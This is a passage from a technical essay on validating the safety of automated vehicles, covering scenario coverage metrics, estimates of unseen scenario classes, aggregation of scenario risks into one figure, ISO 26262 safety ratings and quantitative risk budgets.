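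Despite these results, De Gelder and Op den Camp argue for using parameters rather than only replaying recordings, because recordings cannot cover situations that nobody has recorded and parameters let developers estimate how often situations arise. However, adding more parameters makes the class harder to cover and their probabilities harder to estimate. They suggest continuing to simulate some unparameterised recordings as a check, and they want Regulation 157 to require a justification for the chosen parameters.

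### From the simulator to the road

Both halves of that comparison were run in a simulator, so even a perfect match would not show that the vehicle behaves the same way on the road. That assumption can be false even if the class is uniform and the parameters are well chosen.

One argument against relying on simulation is that a simulator combines many models, including models of the surroundings, the sensors and the behaviour of other road users. Neurohr and colleagues point out that its validity depends on each of these models and on how they interact. A search for dangerous scenarios can find only dangers that the parameters influence and that the simulator calculates accurately. If the simulator does not model camera glare, even a million runs at sunset will not reveal a problem with it. In 2020 Neurohr and colleagues described how to validate simulators as an unsolved research question.

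Defenders of simulation may reply that developers can check a simulator's models against their physical counterparts, or replace some simulated components with real ones. Suppose the simulated vehicle stops from 40 km/h in 14.4 metres, and the real vehicle needs up to a metre more in repeated track runs. The developer can then disregard any simulated pass with less than, say, 2 metres to spare.

This is a good reply for braking, but the original problem remains in another form, because the developer has measured the simulator's error in a few cases and assumes that it is similar in the rest of the class. The error on a wet road may be larger, and errors in simulated perception are probably less regular than errors in braking distance. Engineers are also more likely to discover a false failure than a false pass, because they usually investigate simulated failures but have much less reason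 to investigate one pass among thousands.

### After a software update

Software updates cast doubt on earlier test results as well as on earlier miles driven. The developer therefore needs the further premise that a result still holds for the new version.

Cheng and Yan explain that developers drive on public roads partly to find inputs that cause bad decisions, which they then use to improve the system, but that these discoveries also undermine the classes on which the earlier testing relied. An update can also turn a uniform class into a mixed one. If engineers retrain the part of the software that recognises pedestrians, it may get better at recognising children beside vans but unintentionally get worse at recognising adults with umbrellas.

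The usual answer is regression testing, which means running the old tests again on the new version. This takes little effort in simulation, and the recorded traffic and scenario descriptions can be reused even when the old results no longer apply. A developer may not have to repeat every test. If an update affects only the choice of route and the developer can show that detection and braking are unchanged, the parked-cars results should still hold. Showing this is much harder when a neural network has been retrained. The scenario descriptions also need updating, because new kinds of vehicles appear, traffic rules change, and people may start to behave differently around automated vehicles.

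Hamlet and Taylor doubt that regression tests provide much confidence. They argue that once programmers have corrected the faults that a set of tests exposed, there is no reason to think those tests have any further significance. Similarly, if engineers used the 300 cases behind the claim of a failure rate below 1% to tune the new version, those cases are no longer an independent sample of its behaviour. They no longer support the claim, even if all 300 pass again. The developer can support it again by drawing 300 new cases from the class, provided they all pass. If the update had raised the failure rate to 2%, the new cases would have a 99.8% chance of revealing at least one failure, whereas the old ones might reveal none.

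## Whether the scenario classes cover the whole domain

Suppose the developer has good evidence for every class in its catalogue, including pedestrians beside parked cars, cut-ins and left turns. To claim that the vehicle is safe throughout its ODD, the developer needs the further premise that every situation in the ODD belongs to one of these classes, or that the rest are rare enough to accept. A perfect record in 100 classes does not show that the vehicle can handle an ambulance approaching on the wrong side of the road if none of those classes includes it.

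### What a coverage figure counts

Developers usually cite a coverage figure to support the premise that the scenario classes cover the whole domain. This figure is the share of a reference set that the scenarios include, and it depends heavily on which reference set is used.

A catalogue might have four classes: a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, the vehicle follows another vehicle, it turns left across oncoming traffic, and it passes a cyclist. The relevant ODD attributes are day, night, dry road and wet road. One engineer picks set A from ten hours of recorded driving: four 30-second clips, one for each class, each with a different combination of light and road surface. Another picks set B, nine hours of following other cars on dry roads by day, at all speeds from 20 to 50 km/h.

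| What is counted | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| ODD attributes | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Scenario classes | 4 of 4 (100%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Parameter values (six speed bands in each class) | 4 of 24 (17%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Driving time | 2 minutes of 10 hours (0.3%) | 9 hours of 10 (90%) |

Set A appears complete when coverage is measured by attributes or classes, but it covers almost none of the time. Set B covers most of the time but contains no pedestrians.

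The same thing happens with real data. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in 10 classes from drone videos of German motorways. Their attribute measure is stricter than the one in the table because it counts every pairing of an attribute with a class and can require several examples of each. Set A would score 50% on this measure, since it contains 8 of its 16 pairings. The motorway data scored 100%, with at least ten examples of every pairing, but the scenarios accounted for only about 75% of the driving time.

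In the other 25% of the time, no nearby vehicle was doing anything on the list, or there was no other vehicle at all. De Gelder and colleagues point out that adding a class for driving with no vehicle ahead would bring the time figure to 100%. Such a class is reasonable for an empty motorway, but it would raise the figure by 25 percentage points without any new data. A class named "everything else" would bring the figure to 100% for any recording.

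### Dividing up traffic by argument

Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024), in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, separate coverage, which is a percentage, from completeness, which a catalogue either has or lacks. They call a catalogue sufficiently complete for a given use if it adequately captures all relevant driving situations. Their argument for completeness starts with the whole of traffic and divides it step by step:

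1. Cut each drive into stretches, such as a junction, a roundabout or a section of road, so that every place belongs to one of them.
2. Sort everything within a stretch into six layers: the road itself, roadside structures, temporary changes to either, moving objects, conditions such as weather, and digital information.
3. Within the layer of moving objects, describe how the vehicle relates to one other road user at a time, for instance by following it. These are the "base scenarios".
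4. Build situations with several road users by combining base scenarios.

At each step, the engineer states the opposite claim, such as "the base scenarios are incomplete", and looks for evidence for or against it. Some of the evidence comes from logic. If the engineer has listed the abstract properties that define a base scenario, checking all their meaningful combinations will reveal any that the catalogue lacks. The rest comes from recordings. Glasmacher and colleagues applied their rules to 13,499 recorded movements of road users at four urban junctions and found 59,253 base scenarios, with every second assigned to a base scenario.

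Each classification rule had to define a category by what its members are, to guard against a catch-all "everything else" category. Dividing objects into vehicles and non-vehicles, for example, would have classified every object but hidden the unfamiliar ones among the non-vehicles.

Glasmacher and colleagues acknowledge that four junctions are too few to represent a realistic ODD. More seriously, they assumed a system that responds only to the movements of other road users, and left perception out. A child stepping out at noon and a child in a dark coat stepping out at dusk belong to the same base scenario if they walk the same path. The catalogue could therefore be complete for path planning but incomplete for the camera. De Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, also object that the definition does not explain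 what "adequately" means.

The method is good at finding gaps and records why each class exists. But a division can be logically exhaustive and still too coarse to be useful. For example, the six layers cover a kangaroo on the road as a moving object, but this helps little if the vehicle cannot judge how far away the kangaroo is.

### Counting combinations in recorded drives

The alternative is to list a situation's possible features, work out every allowed combination, and check which ones occur in test drives. With *n* independent yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ combinations. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* arranges the features in a tree so that overtaking, for example, appears only under multi-lane roads, which rules out many combinations that make no sense. Each remaining combination is a scenario class, and coverage is the fraction of these classes observed.

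The researchers ran 100 simulated drives of five minutes on randomly chosen maps with up to 200 vehicles, and analysed each drive once from every vehicle's point of view. This gave them 1,104 hours of driving in 113,767 segments. They then calculated coverage for the whole tree and for parts of it:

| Features included | Share of possible classes observed |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
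| Weather, daylight and traffic density | 97% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads, lanes, signs and other road users | 48% |
| Whole tree | 26% |

The first group reached 100% coverage after 12,233 segments, but the whole tree still had 3,702 unseen classes at the end. Combining groups of features lowered coverage because each group multiplies the number of classes, while most traffic falls into a few of them. In the fourth row, 15 of the 175 observed classes accounted for 75% of the segments.

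A rare combination of features can be missing from the data even when each feature appears many times. Suppose that 5% of segments are at dusk, 3% have heavy rain and 1% include a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. In 10,000 segments, the developer can expect 500, 300 and 100 examples of these features. If the three are independent, they occur together in about one segment in 67,000, so the 10,000 segments probably contain no example of the combination.

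A combination may also be missing because of where the data came from. The simulated drives never combined a yield sign with dense traffic, because the only yield sign on the three maps stood at a junction on a small side road. Other combinations may be missing because they cannot occur. De Gelder, Singh and colleagues give the example of rain inside a tunnel, a gap that does not need to be filled. The tree does not remove every impossible combination, so 26% understates how much of real traffic the drives contained.

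The same problem of combinations arises within a class. The 2025 review by de Gelder and colleagues describes a method by Weissensteiner and colleagues that breaks the ODD into logical scenarios and calculates how well the tests cover each parameter. A developer who knows how often each value occurs on the road can weight the values by frequency. If 98% of pedestrians move at less than 2 m/s, tests from 0.5 to 2 m/s cover 60% of the range from 0.5 to 3 m/s but represent nearly all pedestrians.

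This method cannot establish that the catalogue is complete, because it assumes that the logical scenarios cover the ODD. It also scores each parameter separately. If six parameters have ten values each, ten runs can cover all 60 values and score 100% while testing only 10 of the million possible combinations. Developers cannot run every combination either. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* estimated how many concrete scenarios would be needed to replace the distance that a road test requires, and found that developers could feasibly simulate only about a tenth of that number.

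### When to stop looking for new classes

As recordings accumulate, new classes appear less and less often. Glasmacher and colleagues saw this in their junction data, but a developer cannot tell from a flattening curve when to stop recording.

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) derives a stopping rule from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets of football pictures someone has to buy to own the complete set. The developer sorts the recorded scenarios into types and counts each type, then adds an imaginary type that nobody has seen, gives it a probability *p*, and scales down the other probabilities so they still add up to 1. A computer draws scenarios at random until every type, including the imaginary one, has appeared, and repeats this thousands of times. *S* is the number of draws that was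 enough in 95% of the repetitions. If the developer has more than *S* recordings and no new type has appeared in them, the catalogue of types counts as complete.

For a fictional motorway catalogue of 15 fairly common types, *S* was 2,991 when *p* was one in 1,000 and 29,966 when it was one in 10,000. Both are close to 3/*p*, the formula for crash-free miles with a new type in place of a crash. For a fictional city catalogue of 30 types, the rarest with a probability of one in 10,000, *S* was 46,007 even when *p* was one in 1,000, because rare types already in the catalogue took a long time to appear.

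Here, "complete" means only that a missing scenario type with a probability of *p* or more would very likely have appeared in the recordings. A type that occurs once in a million scenarios has a 97% chance of not appearing in 30,000 recordings. The developer has to decide how small *p* should be, based partly on how much harm an overlooked type could do.

The rule also requires independent samples, data from everywhere the vehicle will drive, and a way to detect new types. Hauer and colleagues based another of their catalogues on American recordings that earlier researchers had sorted by hand into six types they had defined. Every recording had to go into one of those six types, so the sorting could not reveal a new one.

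### The chance that the next scenario is new

The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which also bears Alan Turing's name, does not require the developer to choose a *p*. It estimates the chance that the next observation will belong to a class that has not appeared so far. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls this chance the "missing mass". If *f*₁ is the number of classes seen exactly once in *n* observations, then

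missing mass ≈ *f*₁ / *n*.

The reason is that any given observation, had it come last, would have been the first of its class only if that class was seen exactly once in the data. This is true of *f*₁ of the *n* observations.

Suppose a developer has sorted 10,000 recorded scenarios into classes, and 12 of the classes have a single example. The estimated probability that the next scenario belongs to an unseen class is 12/10,000, or about one in 830. A vehicle that meets 20 scenarios an hour would then encounter an unseen class roughly every 42 hours, and a fleet of 100 vehicles driving ten hours a day would do so about 24 times a day. Most of these encounters may be harmless. The estimate covers only how often they happen, so the risk they add has to be calculated separately.

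The estimate assumes that all observations, including the next one, are independent and come from a single distribution, and that the developer sorts them correctly into fixed classes. Observations from recorded drives are often not independent. A test vehicle that passes the same unusual roadworks five times in a week records that class five times, so it no longer counts as seen once. If 12 further classes were seen more than once only because of such repeats, the estimate should be 0.24%. Sorting errors can also make the estimate too low, for instance when software assigns an unfamiliar situation to the nearest known class.

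The estimate also has ordinary sampling error. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) proves that its mean squared error is at most about 0.62/*n*. For 10,000 observations, this corresponds to a root-mean-square error of at most about 0.8 percentage points, more than six times the estimate. The bound is this large because it has to hold even for the least favourable distribution. Treating the 12 as a Poisson count gives a rough 95% range of 0.06% to 0.21%, provided the assumptions hold.

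### Finer classes leave more unseen

The developer could easily reduce the 0.12% estimate to zero by merging each of the 12 single-example classes with a larger neighbour. Splitting every class by light, weather and road surface might leave 300 classes with one example each, which would raise the estimate to 3%. The recordings would be the same in all three cases. Whether a class counts as unseen depends on the catalogue, so an estimate of the missing mass means little without the catalogue used to calculate it.

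*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) studies this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. It extends the Good–Turing idea to cover classes with too few examples as well as those with none. It splits 14 activities by sensor tilt into 44 classes, then by movement intensity into 78. The share of probability in classes with too few examples rises with each split. In a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lies in classes with fewer than five examples. The figure is similar for the diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions.

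None of these data come from driving, and 95% would be the wrong number to use for a vehicle. It could be too low even for the sensors, because Pal and colleagues calculated their percentages from observed frequencies, which give a class with no examples a probability of zero. Their point about merging does apply to vehicles, because merging classes can only increase the number of examples in each. A coarse catalogue therefore gives a lower bound on the gaps in a finer one.

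Dividing scenarios into narrow classes leaves many classes without any tests, but a developer can't solve this by always choosing broad ones, because cases in a broad class are less likely to behave alike. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) examine a related trade-off between the quality of the classes and the amount of data needed to call a catalogue complete. They trained a neural network to sort motorway recordings into catalogues of different sizes and applied Hauer's stopping rule to them.

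Choosing the classes by their relevance to the system seems the best solution. The colour of the car ahead needs no separate classes if the automated vehicle senses only by radar, but it may need them if the vehicle relies on a camera. The same catalogue of classes can therefore be detailed enough for one vehicle but too coarse for another.

### New traffic, and conditions outside the ODD

A catalogue that was complete when it was finished can become incomplete without any change to the vehicle. Glasmacher and colleagues mention new types of road user and new road layouts as reasons to keep comparing it with current traffic. If delivery robots appear on the pavements a month after the 10,000 scenarios were recorded, the Good–Turing estimate will still be 0.12%. Recent recordings would reveal the change, but a developer who pools them with years of older data will notice it late.

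The ODD is only part of the operational domain, so even 100% coverage of the ODD leaves out everything else the vehicle may meet in service.

A vehicle designed for motorways without pedestrians may encounter a driver who has got out of a broken-down car. The ADS then has to recognise that it has left its ODD and either hand over to a person or bring the vehicle to a safe state. This monitoring has to be tested in its own scenarios, including difficult ones such as fog that thickens gradually. A catalogue drawn up only from conditions inside the ODD would contain none of them. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), ISO 21448 explicitly extends hazard identification beyond the ODD.

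Scenario classes can also miss conditions that the ODD includes but its description does not mention. The three statements in Shakeri's motorway example do not mention weather, so the ODD includes fog. A developer who took the list of attributes from those statements would not check whether the scenarios include fog too. Standard lists of attributes, such as the one in ISO 34503, make this mistake less likely, but no list can include every attribute. Shakeri notes that only some standards include the type of asphalt.

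### What coverage scores and road tests can establish

*SCOUT* (2025) describes coverage as how fully a dataset includes all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the ODD. Nobody could calculate this, because it would require a list of all possible hazards. Published scores measure something narrower, and some are easy to misread.

*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) rates programs that generate test scenarios with an "ODD Coverage Score" out of 100. The score is 100 times the average of six marks, each between 0.1 and 1, for road types, pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, road layout, interactions, the user's control over the scenarios, and regional traffic rules. A program with the lowest mark for vulnerable road users and full marks for everything else scores 85. The score may help someone choose between programs,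 but it does not measure the share of an ODD that a set of tests covers.

The 2025 review by de Gelder and colleagues concludes that no single metric captures coverage, and lists validating, combining and standardising metrics as open problems. For a fixed list of classes or attributes, a coverage figure shows which entries have no scenarios, and so where to collect more. Judging whether the list itself is right is harder and requires other evidence. For unknown hazardous scenarios, ISO 21448 recommends methods such as exploring real traffic and long-term fleet testing.

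Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce road testing, including scenario-based tests and simulated drives, and found that none could fully replace it. Road testing can reveal situations that nobody had thought to list, but the formula for the required distance is valid only if the test routes adequately represent the situations that the vehicle will meet. A million kilometres on the same ring road, for example, would include very few children stepping out from between parked cars.

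## Adding scenario risks up to one figure for the domain

Even when a catalogue covers the whole ODD, testing against it gives the developer a separate result for each scenario. The vehicle may cope with nearly all cut-ins and a slightly smaller share of hidden-pedestrian cases, but anyone deciding whether to deploy it needs to know the total harm to expect across all scenarios. *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles* (Weissensteiner and Stettinger, 2024) describes a gap between assessing a vehicle in individual scenarios and deriving an explainable statement about its whole ODD.

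The obvious bridge is a weighted sum. If the vehicle meets class *i* λᵢ times per hour, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that such an encounter ends in harm, then

risk per hour = Σ λᵢ*p*ᵢ + λᵤ*p*ᵤ.

The last term does the same for all the classes that are missing from the catalogue. "Harm" has to mean one thing throughout, such as a moderate injury or worse, so a developer who sets limits for several levels of injury needs a sum for each. With invented numbers and three known classes, the calculation looks like this:

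| Class | Encounters per hour | Probability of harm per encounter | Harm per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Hidden pedestrians | 0.05 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Debris on the road | 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | | | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

The total is one harmful event in about 11 million hours. An encounter with debris is 2,000 times as dangerous as a cut-in, but the two classes contribute equally to the total because debris is much rarer.

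If the same vehicle moves to a city where it meets 0.2 hidden pedestrians per hour, that row rises to 2 × 10⁻⁷ and the total to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is 2.7 times as high as before, although every test result is the same. The total would also rise if the developer had overlooked a class that the vehicle meets once in 1,000 hours, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm each time. That class would add 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than the three known classes combined before the move. The Good–Turing estimate can help the developer judge how often unknown classes occur, but the developer still has to assume how dangerous they are.

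### What the sum requires

Exposure has to be estimated from recordings that match the places, seasons and hours in which the vehicle will drive. It also depends on the vehicle itself. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, point out that an ADS chooses its own speed and distances, so its earlier decisions partly determine the situations it gets into. A vehicle that leaves a long gap will probably have more cars cut in than the human drivers in the recordings did.

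The probability of harm is an average over the class, in which each combination of parameter values should be weighted by how often it occurs. Developers often divide a parameter's range into bins and test one value from each, which Weissensteiner and Stettinger identify as a source of error. When the child appears 20 metres ahead between parked cars, a vehicle with the same braking figures as before stops safely from 45 km/h but hits the child at any speed above about 49 km/h. A developer who tests only 45 km/h might count the whole bin from 40 to 50 km/h as a pass, although roughly a tenth of it fails.

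The plain sum also assumes that no encounter belongs to two classes. Suppose the catalogue contains both "hidden pedestrians", at 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and "heavy rain", at 3 × 10⁻⁸, and that 1 × 10⁻⁸ of each comes from pedestrians hidden in heavy rain. Adding the two gives 8 × 10⁻⁸, which counts those injuries twice. The correct figure is 7 × 10⁻⁸:

risk(A or B) = risk(A) + risk(B) − risk(A and B).

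A developer who cannot estimate the overlap between scenario classes can leave it in the sum, which then overestimates the risk. With a hundred heavily overlapping classes, however, the overestimate could be large enough that an acceptable vehicle fails.

### Estimating harm that is too rare to observe

In the row for hidden pedestrians, the probability of injury per encounter is one in a million. If the developer simulates encounters in the proportions found on the road, a million runs will produce about one injury and may well produce none. To reduce the standard error to 10% of the estimate, the developer needs about 100 injuries, and therefore about 100 million runs.

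Importance sampling makes the dangerous cases more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. If a combination of parameter values *x* has probability density *f*(*x*) on the road and *g*(*x*) in the simulation, each injury counts as *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*) instead of 1.

Suppose that a pedestrian appears very close to the vehicle in one encounter in 10,000, that 1% of these close encounters end in injury, and that no other encounters do. The developer adjusts the simulator so that half its runs are close encounters. This makes them 5,000 times as common as on the road, so each injury counts as 1/5,000. Out of 10,000 runs, 5,000 are close encounters and about 50 of them end in injury. The estimated risk is 50 × 1/5,000 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million, which matches the true risk. Ordinary simulation would have needed about 50 million runs to produce 50 injuries.

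The method works well if the developer knows roughly where the danger lies. If the camera also overlooks some pedestrians 30 metres away, the altered simulation may contain none of them, and the estimate will be too low even though its calculated error looks small. The weights also have to be right for rare combinations, which few recordings contain.

Extreme value methods start from near misses instead. The analyst fits a curve to the closest encounters and extends it to the point of contact. A common measure of closeness is the time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the vehicle is approaching it. Suppose this time drops below one second in one encounter in 1,000, and the shortfall follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 seconds. In those encounters, the chance that the shortfall reaches the full second is e⁻¹⁰, so the estimated probability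 of a collision across all encounters is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ per encounter.

This estimate requires no observed collisions, but it is very sensitive to the fitted curve. With a mean shortfall of 0.12 seconds, it would be 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, more than five times as high. The extrapolation also assumes that collisions arise in the same way as near misses. A vehicle that brakes slightly late will have many near misses, but one that completely fails to detect a pedestrian may collide without any earlier near misses.

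Errors in the rows carry over into the total. If each row in the table has a standard error of half its value and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total has a standard error of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁸, or 32%. If all three rows come from a simulator that overestimates braking performance, their errors have the same sign and add up to 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, or 50% of the total.

The developer also can't set a row to zero just because the vehicle passed every test. If the vehicle has passed 1,000 independent runs with debris, the developer can be 95% confident only that the probability of harm per encounter is below about 0.003. At 0.001 encounters per hour, the debris row could be as high as 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 33 times the total in the table.

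### Three classes from 63 hours of driving

De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues made an early calculation of this kind in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (2021). They studied an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, with a human driver ready to take over. This system is therefore not an ADS, but the method is meant for ADSs.

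De Gelder and colleagues took their exposure data from 20 experienced drivers who each drove a 50 km route six times, for a total of 63 hours. The recordings contained 1,300 cases in which the vehicle ahead slowed down, 297 cut-ins and 291 approaches to a slower vehicle. For each class, they fitted a distribution to the parameters and ran 10,000 ordinary simulations. They then built an importance-sampling distribution around the 200 runs with the shortest time to collision and simulated again. To estimate injuries from collisions, they used a published model, based on 1,406 rear-end crashes, that estimates the probability of a moderate or worse injury from the change in speed and seat-belt use.

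They report the risks with a driver as backup. Multiplying their exposures by their injury probabilities without a backup gives the last column:

| Class | Encounters per hour | Injuries per hour, driver as backup | Injuries per hour, no backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead slows down | 20.6 | 5.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Cut-in | 4.71 | 1.75 × 10⁻⁵ | about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Approach to a slower vehicle | 4.62 | 7.68 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

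De Gelder and colleagues do not add up the risks of the three classes, since three classes are far from a whole domain. They suggest starting from an existing list of 67 classes and expect a complex ODD to need more. With a driver, the three risks would add up to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ injuries per hour, or one injury in 43,000 hours. Cut-ins make up three quarters of that sum, because they happen too fast for the driver to help, but only about 5% of the sum without a driver. A developer who used the first column to decide where a driverless vehicle needs the most work would choose the wrong class.

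The classes probably overlap as well. The search for slower vehicles picked out any vehicle ahead travelling at 90% of the car's speed or less, which can include a vehicle that has just cut in.

For the approach to a slower vehicle, the standard error is almost as large as the estimate, and it covers only the random error of the simulation. The exposures are also uncertain. The number of encounters per hour would follow a Poisson distribution if encounters occurred independently at a constant rate, but de Gelder and colleagues could clearly reject this for all three classes. Expected numbers still add up correctly, but the rates evidently vary with factors such as road type, so they may not hold for another route. The drivers also covered this route only in daytime and good weather.

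When de Gelder and colleagues limited the car's braking to 3 m/s², as on a slippery road, the risk from a slowing vehicle ahead rose about fiftyfold. Spending 1% of driving time on such roads would raise the average risk for this scenario class by about half, provided that vehicles ahead slowed down equally often and equally hard in all conditions. De Gelder and colleagues note that this kind of independence assumption may be difficult to justify.

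### How splitting a situation lowers its safety rating

Under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, engineers rate each hazardous event separately, and the procedure has no step for adding up the risks of different events. They assign each event an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. They score severity and controllability from 0 to 3 and exposure from 0 to 4, with a high controllability score meaning that people can hardly prevent the harm. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), the sum of the three scores determines the level: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Each point stands for roughly a factor of ten, so adding an event's scores is like multiplying its exposure, severity and controllability.

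Suppose a steering fault can cause a fatal, unavoidable crash whenever the car is on a motorway, and the car spends 20% of its operating time there. Severity and controllability both score 3. Exposure scores 4, because the standard's guidance assigns 4 to situations that take up more than 10% of operating time, 3 to those between 1% and 10%, and 2 to those below 1%. The three scores add up to 10, so the event gets ASIL D.

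Now an engineer divides motorway driving by lane, traffic, weather and light into forty situations that each take up 0.5% of the time. For each situation, exposure falls to 2, which lowers the sum to 8 and the rating to ASIL B.

The split does not change how dangerous the car is. If the fault occurs *r* times per hour of operation and always kills someone on a motorway, the risk is 0.2*r* before the split and 40 × 0.005*r* = 0.2*r* after it. But the lower rating permits a higher *r*. The standard's target for random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ at ASIL B, so the tolerated risk rises from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour.

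Merging the results afterwards does not correct the problem. A safety goal is a top-level safety requirement that follows from a hazardous event, and developers may combine similar goals into one. Under the rule quoted in *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020), the combined goal takes the highest level among its parts, so forty goals at level B become one goal at level B.

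ISO 26262 tells developers not to describe situations so finely that the rating drops inappropriately. That should rule out the forty slices, but engineers still have to judge how fine is too fine, and they sometimes have good reasons to go into detail. *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014) argues that the standard's tables may give exposures that are too high. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, note that developers can add further conditions for a collision to the scenario, which may lower its exposure. If the steering fault could kill only when another vehicle was alongside, it would be right to count only that time, because the fault would be harmless otherwise. The forty slices, however, still add up to all the dangerous time.

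Another weakness of the exposure score is that engineers can base it either on how often a situation occurs or on how much of the operating time it takes up, as *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out. A car that is driven for 400 hours a year and meets 0.05 hidden pedestrians per hour has 20 such encounters a year. That is more than one a month, which scores 3 by frequency. If each encounter lasts three seconds, they take up one minute of the year, which scores 2 at most by duration. For severe and uncontrollable harm, a score of 3 gives ASIL C, while a score of 2 gives ASIL B.

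Werling and colleagues also criticise the standard for applying the same implicit risk limit to every hazard, however many hazards there are. ISO 21448 can lead to a similar problem. As Betschinske and colleagues describe its procedure, the developer derives and checks a target separately for each type of hazardous behaviour. Meeting every target then keeps the total risk acceptable only if the targets add up to an acceptable figure.

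### Budgets for collisions

Warg and colleagues propose replacing the ratings with a "quantitative risk norm", which sets a maximum frequency for the consequences the vehicle may cause at each level of severity. Their example has three classes for injuries, from light to fatal, and three for incidents that injure nobody, such as frightening a pedestrian or denting a bumper.

The developer then sorts everything that could go wrong into incident types and gives each one a frequency limit, which becomes a safety goal. For pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, the example has three types: a close approach without contact, a collision below 10 km/h, and a collision between 10 and 70 km/h. Each type contributes to one or more consequence classes, and for every class *j* the contributions *f* of all incident types *k* have to stay below the limit *F*:

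Σₖ *f*ⱼₖ < *F*ⱼ.

Warg and colleagues assume for illustration that 70% of the slow collisions cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. If the developer allows 2 × 10⁻⁷ slow collisions per hour, these collisions use 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ of the light-injury budget and 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ of the moderate-injury budget. If the moderate-injury budget is 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, all other incident types together may use at most 0.4 × 10⁻⁷ of it.

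Warg and colleagues' norm is a good answer to the problem of the forty slices, although they do not discuss that case. A crash caused by the steering fault counts towards the same budget whichever slice it happens in, so the developer gains nothing by describing motorways in more detail. Splitting an incident type does not help either, because the parts together still have to fit within the limit. Warg and colleagues raise a similar objection to how ISO 26262 treats software. The ASIL A rating of a safety goal can pass to thousands of software elements, each of which only has to meet ASIL A, even though any of them could cause the same accident.

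They also argue that the norm lets a developer show that the safety goals are complete. The developer can define incident types that cover every conceivable collision, even though nobody can list all the situations that could arise on a city street.

This is true of the goals, but the developer still has to show that the vehicle meets them. The budget covers a collision with an ambulance on the wrong side of the road even if nobody thought of the scenario. But estimating how often such collisions will happen requires the same exposures and probabilities as before, including those for unknown classes. Warg and colleagues accept that engineers will still need to analyse scenarios when they design the system.

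The norm also does not specify who sets the limits or how low they should be. Warg and colleagues acknowledge that some people will object to a document that states how many deaths per hour are permissible, though they believe current standards do the same less openly. Like Koopman and Widen, they would be unlikely to accept even a low total if everyone killed were a child.

### A falling tree and a blocked lane

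Werling and colleagues describe how BMW estimated such frequencies for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The method supported the company's release decision and the regulatory approval. The numbers in their examples are simplified.

The acceptance criterion is that the system must cause fewer injuries than human drivers do in the same conditions. In the example, human drivers have 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, so the limit for severe injuries or worse is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. All "hazard scenarios", meaning traffic situations in which the wrong behaviour could lead to harm, share this budget. For short-lived scenarios, the risk is

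(scenarios per hour) × (probability of the wrong behaviour) × (probability of a collision) × (probability of injury),

where each probability assumes that the preceding steps have happened. For situations that last, such as following a truck, the first two factors become the share of driving time and the number of failures per hour. Both readings of "exposure" thus have a place, and the kind of scenario determines which one applies.

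One hazard scenario is a tree that falls onto the motorway. Werling and colleagues assume one reported case in Germany in ten years and cautiously double this to one tree every five years. The car keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, so the tree is dangerous only if it falls into the gap between them. They estimate 6 × 10⁻⁹ such events per hour, allowing for the total number of motorway lanes, the size of the gap and the speed of traffic in a jam. They then assume that the system never reacts, that a collision is certain and that one collision in ten causes a severe injury. The resulting risk is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, or 0.4% of the budget, and they accept it without simulating the scenario or adding a safety requirement.

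Adding the risks together prevents another form of slicing, in which a developer dismisses any number of rare scenarios one by one as negligible. Each scenario uses up part of the risk budget, and 250 scenarios with the same risk as the falling tree would exhaust it.

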